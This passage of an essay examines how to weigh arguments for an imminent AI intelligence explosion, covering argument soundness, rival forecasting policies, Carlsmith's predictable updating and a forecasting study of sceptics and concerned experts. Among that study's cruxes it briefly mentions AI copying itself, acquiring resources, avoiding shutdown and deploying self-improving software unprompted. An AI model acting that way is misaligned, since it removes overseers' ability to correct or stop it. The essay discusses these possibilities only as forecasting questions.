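The result depends mostly on the first column. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating it by judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For an intelligence explosion, the theory might be the economists' view of how research effort produces ideas, and the model might be the growth equation with fixed values of *a* and *b*. If the listener assigns a probability of 0.8 to the theory, 0.4 to the model and 0.95 to the arithmetic, the chance that all three hold is about 0.3. Perfect arithmetic would barely raise that figure, but settling what the returns to research are could double it.

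A theory can fail for a reason nobody at the time could have listed. Lord Kelvin used the earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know about radioactivity, which also heats the earth. Mistakes can also make the outcome bigger than expected. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.

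### What the formula leaves open

A sceptic can object that the listener isn't free to give the argument a 30 percent chance of being sound. If a sound argument makes an explosion 90 percent likely, the probability of an explosion must be at least 0.9 times the probability that the argument is sound. Someone who gave an explosion a 1 percent chance before she heard the argument could therefore have given the argument at most a 1.1 percent chance of being sound. This is the earlier constraint on premises and conclusions in a different form. The formula is compatible both with the sceptic's view that the low prior shows the argument is probably unsound and with the advocate's view that the argument shows the prior was too low.

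But it does narrow the disagreement. If the listener initially gave the argument a 1 percent chance of being sound, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 to reach 5 percent, and about 42 to reach 30 percent. The students who judged syllogisms achieved ratios between 5 and 9 on much easier material. So failing to find a flaw might take her to 5 percent, but to reach 30 percent she needs to be unusually hard to fool or have further evidence for the premises. METR's finding that AI has greatly increased Anthropic's research labour is evidence of this kind. She and the sceptic can now argue about how strong that evidence is, which is easier than arguing about whether the conclusion is absurd.

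A second argument would also help if it didn't share the first one's mistakes. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments against danger from black holes, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. If the listener had two independent arguments for an explosion and gave each a 30 percent chance of being sound, there would be a 49 percent chance that both were unsound, and her probability of an explosion would rise from 28 to about 47 percent. But the estimates of the returns to research overlap, so they don't count as independent arguments.

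The formula undermines extreme scepticism most, and this application is closer to its original use. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the probability of an explosion at one in a million. If there is a 10 percent chance that her argument is flawed, and she would give an explosion 3 percent in that case, her overall probability is about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 times her original figure.

### Common sense, many perspectives or one good argument

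People who think about how to reason under this much uncertainty have proposed policies that give quite different answers for the same case. The figures that follow are invented.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends using common sense as a prior. You start from what a broad range of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had a similar idea earlier. Bayes' theorem doesn't supply a person's first priors, and Reid thought they should come from common sense (Econlib 2005). Suppose those trustworthy people would give an explosion by 2030 a 3 percent chance, and the evidence of the past two years would multiply their odds by 4. Your estimate should then be about 11 percent.

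The trouble with deferring to trustworthy people is that they have been slow to recognise progress in AI, as the superforecasters were with the Mathematical Olympiad. If everyone waits for such people to change their minds, nobody will raise the alarm. Beckstead can answer that his rule concerns what they would think if they had the listener's evidence, which may differ from what they think today. This answer works if the listener shows them the evidence. If she only imagines their reaction, she will probably imagine them agreeing with her.

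Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes a second policy. A sequence thinker builds one chain of reasoning, makes her best guess at each link and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker consults several perspectives, from detailed models to crude resemblances. She combines them "by weighing their conclusions against each other" (Karnofsky, quoted in the reference entry *Sequence vs cluster thinking*) and lets no single line of reasoning dominate, however extreme its conclusion.

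*Sequence thinking vs cluster thinking* compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds basic research in the hope of eventually colonising space. A sequence thinker may prefer the research, because a tiny chance of helping an astronomical number of people can outweigh a great many vaccinations. A cluster thinker limits the weight of that calculation because it is so uncertain. She gives a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times better.

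Someone estimating the probability of an imminent intelligence explosion might give the direct argument a fifth of the weight and divide the rest equally between the record of steady growth and the opinion of forecasters. If the probabilities from these sources are 90, 2 and 10 percent respectively, the weighted average is about 23 percent. If an advocate then raises the direct argument's probability to 99.9 percent, the average rises by only about two percentage points.

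But this policy could also make her wrong about the helium balloon. She has seen cups, stones and rubber fall, and together these observations might outweigh one correct calculation. Karnofsky can reply that a perspective's weight should depend on how well people have tested it. People have tested the physics of buoyancy well enough to give it nearly all of the weight, which isn't true of the growth equation for AI research. Double counting is a harder problem. "It sounds like science fiction", "most people don't believe it" and "that's what cults say" may look like three perspectives, but they are mostly one reaction to how strange the claim is.

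Karnofsky also concedes that people who rely on cluster thinking often have reasonable beliefs about unfamiliar topics but "don't improve nearly as much with more study". Cluster thinking is therefore a better policy for the listener when she first hears the argument than after six months of reading.

The third policy is to follow the best argument you can find. In its simplest form, this policy gives an explosion a probability of 90 percent. It also leads someone who reads Velikovsky without his critics to accept his revision of ancient history. A more careful person includes her doubts about the argument in the calculation, as the soundness formula requires, and gets 28 percent. The great advantage of this policy is that she can find her mistakes. If somebody shows that the returns to research are 0.8, she knows which number to change and how the result changes. Someone who just felt that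 an explosion was about 23 percent likely may not know how to revise that estimate.

She still can't list the objections that nobody has thought of, just as Kelvin couldn't have listed radioactivity. To allow for them, she has to ask how often arguments of this kind fail, which means taking the outside view again. This is why the careful versions of the three policies give fairly similar answers here, between 11 and 28 percent. The inputs are invented, so this similarity is not evidence about AI. But under all three policies, the strangeness of an explosion affects the answer but doesn't determine it by itself. Someone who knows little about AI should probably start with common sense or a cluster, and rely more on the argument as she learns to check it.

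### Evidence that is already foreseeable

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, first heard about the danger from AI at a picnic in 2013. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He soon came to think the argument deserved to be taken seriously, but it still didn't feel real to him. When much better chatbots arrived, he became more worried, even though he had expected them.

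Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that it is usually a mistake to remain unconvinced now if you expect foreseeable evidence to convince you later. In Bayesian reasoning, your present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, each weighted by how likely you are to end up with it. So if you expect to be convinced later, you should be partly convinced now.

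In his example, someone gives an 80 percent chance that the next generation of AI, then a hypothetical GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Her probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 percent. But GPT-6 still seems far away, so she may guess that a scary smart one would raise her estimate only to 20 percent, which puts her probability today at 18 percent. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she will then jump to 50 percent after seeing only what she already expected to see.

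The same reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 2 percent chance of one by 2030. She also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that, within a year, AI agents will produce open-ended research that the original investigators accept, and she agrees that this would raise her estimate to 20 percent. Then her estimate should already be at least 10 percent. To keep it at 2 percent, she has to say that such research is at most 10 percent likely, or that it wouldn't raise her estimate above 4 percent.

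The chance that your probability will ever rise *x*-fold can't be more than 1/*x*. This is a severe limit for people who give very low figures. Carlsmith applies it to Thorstad, who had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2 percent. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that it makes sense to estimate such risks at all. The limit also applies to very high figures. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure that an explosion is coming must be at least 99 percent sure that her confidence will never fall to 99 percent.

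Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. These figures imply only about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. He realised that with such a system in front of him, he would be far more frightened than an 8 percent risk would justify, and he more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

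A rational person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will move, though people sometimes conclude that she never should be able to. Carlsmith describes someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill her. She therefore puts her chance of dying at 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10 percent.

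A sceptic about an explosion can be in the same position. Suppose she thinks AI has a 75 percent chance of taking over most AI research by 2029, and a 4 percent chance of causing an explosion if it does. Her overall figure is 3 percent, and she should expect it to rise to 4 percent if AI does take over. If it rises to 40 percent, either she has learned something surprising or her earlier figure was badly wrong.

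The rule assumes that the listener trusts her later judgement. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will feel the plane is likely to crash once she is aboard, but that is no reason to expect a crash now. Similarly, a brilliant AI demonstration could overwhelm the listener without giving her any evidence about whether AI progress speeds up further progress. Carlsmith accepts that whether to trust one's later judgement is a judgement call, but he generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more. The listener can do better by stating now what a result would have to show before it should change her mind. AI-produced research that investigators accept would meet that test for the first requirement of an explosion, while another mathematics medal for an AI would add very little.

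Carlsmith's point is also a reason to distrust surface absurdity. A village of 25 simulated people made him take more seriously the idea that we live in a computer simulation, although he had already been sure that somebody would soon build something like it. The only thing that had changed about the idea was that it felt less strange. If the listener expects an intelligence explosion to sound less absurd after a few more years of the progress she already predicts, then part of its absurdity is only unfamiliarity, and she can discount that part now.

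None of this justifies keeping an old estimate for consistency. If a sceptic gave an intelligence explosion a one-in-a-million chance and now thinks 20 percent is right, she should say "oops", as Carlsmith recommends, rather than pick a number in between to make her earlier estimate look less wrong.

### What happened when the two sides talked

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for the study, which they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of this second group.

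The participants read background material, debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

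| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| The same, at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| AI better than people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90 percent | 88 percent |
| World economy grows more than 15 percent in some year by 2070 | 2 percent | 43 percent |
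| Date when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in estimates at the end had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each side could state the other's best arguments well. The two sides agreed that AI would surpass people at most mental work this century, but disagreed about how fast the consequences would follow. On economic growth, the question closest to an intelligence explosion, the highest forecast among the sceptics (11.2 percent) was below the lowest among the concerned group (15 percent).

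The project also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair. Another was whether an AI would, unprompted, write and deploy software better than itself at writing AI software. A sceptic under the pseudonym Ash thought this 10 percent likely. If it happened, Ash's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. A concerned participant called Pascal thought it 75 percent likely, and his estimate would rise from 9 to 10 percent. So evidence of self-improvement may do little to settle the argument about catastrophe, even if it settles the one about an explosion.

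*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about the danger at Harvard, found a very different result. Their median estimate of existential risk, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Those who had been less familiar with the subject changed their estimates more. They had chosen to attend, and opinions at the end of a talk may not last. But the contrast makes sense if an argument changes people's minds most the first time they hear it, because the forecasters had already heard the main arguments and decided how much they were worth.

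The two sides could agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion because they started with different priors. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a prior of 0.1 percent to 0.4 percent and a prior of 25 percent to 57 percent. Both updates are correct, but they widen the gap in percentage points. Continued disagreement therefore doesn't show that the arguments were worthless or that either side was stubborn.

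People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is plausible may not both be entitled to their priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that if two rational people start from the same priors, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Real people start from different priors, but Hanson has argued that they should treat the way they got them as a kind of evidence, an idea that *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* examines. If a listener would have found an explosion perfectly plausible had she grown up among programmers in San Francisco, her sense of what is plausible depends partly on where she lived, and so does the programmers'.

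Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants all agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Their priors reflected broad habits of thought. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. In the case of an intelligence explosion, the sceptics find it extraordinary that research would suddenly accelerate, while the concerned participants find it extraordinary that research would keep to a human pace once machines were doing it.

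The two sides also trusted different people. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question said their estimates would stay the same even if leading alignment researchers halved theirs. The sceptics said real demonstrations of danger would sway them more than theory. That policy is reasonable, but Carlsmith's limit applies to it. As Rosenberg and colleagues note, someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that it will end up above 1 percent.

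The study was small and deliberately recruited people who disagreed, so it can't show how often argument changes minds in general. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had tried an adversarial collaboration said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of the forecasts were also unstable. One scenario, in which AI kills growing numbers of people in two incidents, made the median concerned participant more worried after ten minutes' thought but less worried after an hour, perhaps because such incidents might provoke governments to act.

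Still, the disagreement seems to be mostly about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent optimists and pessimists said on a popular podcast, and also found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and views of cause and effect, much less in their moral values. Such differences should shrink as evidence arrives, though perhaps not before people have to decide what to do.

### Acting on an improbable claim

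Several of the sceptics found their own low estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another said that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

An improbable claim can be worth studying even when it doesn't yet justify expensive action. Suppose that preparing for an explosion would cost $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if one came. Preparation is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.5 percent. The listener puts it at 0.3 percent, so she wouldn't prepare. But she thinks a good study has a 10 percent chance of raising her estimate to 2 percent, and would otherwise lower it to about 0.1 percent. At 2 percent, preparation would bring an expected net gain of $3 billion. A 10 percent chance of that gain makes the study worth up to $300 million to her, because it might change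 her decision. For someone who puts the probability of an explosion at one in a million, the same study can't be worth more than $200,000.

The value of studying a risk also rises with the stakes. Ord and colleagues observe that an additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same chance of a house fire doesn't. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a similar lesson from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after NASA managers dismissed warnings from the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning about it seriously. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people often have to decide without such trials.

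Without limits, this principle would let anyone command attention by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for $20 and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he can do it, your $20 saves a thousand lives on average, which is an excellent bargain. If you lower the probability, he can promise to save more lives.

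One reply is that the man can name any number he likes, so promising a quadrillion lives makes him no more credible than promising a trillion. You can reasonably lower the probability you give his promise at least as fast as he raises the number. A cluster thinker would limit the weight of his argument whatever number he named. Ord and colleagues discuss a related worry, that nobody can completely rule out the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. An advocate who wants to escape that reply has to describe a mechanism that makes disaster more likely under one course of action than the other.

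*Big Bang, Low Bar* says that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny, and it recommends considering how credible those people are. Checking credibility is essential because a mugger can claim a high probability too. The relevant probability is the one the listener reaches after discounting for the possibility that she is being fooled. For most of the methods in this dispute, it is somewhere between a tenth of a percent and a few tens of percent, far higher than she would give a mugger's claim.

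She can also require a claim to pass tests before she gives it more attention. The Los Alamos calculation of whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere was such a test, and it cost far less than the bomb. For an intelligence explosion, the next steps would be to repeat METR's investigation at other companies, measure how much a shortage of computing power holds researchers back, and see whether each gain in speed is bigger than the last. Any of these could raise or lower her estimate. She can give the visitors in robes an hour, and no more than that unless they name something she could check before their UFO is due to land.
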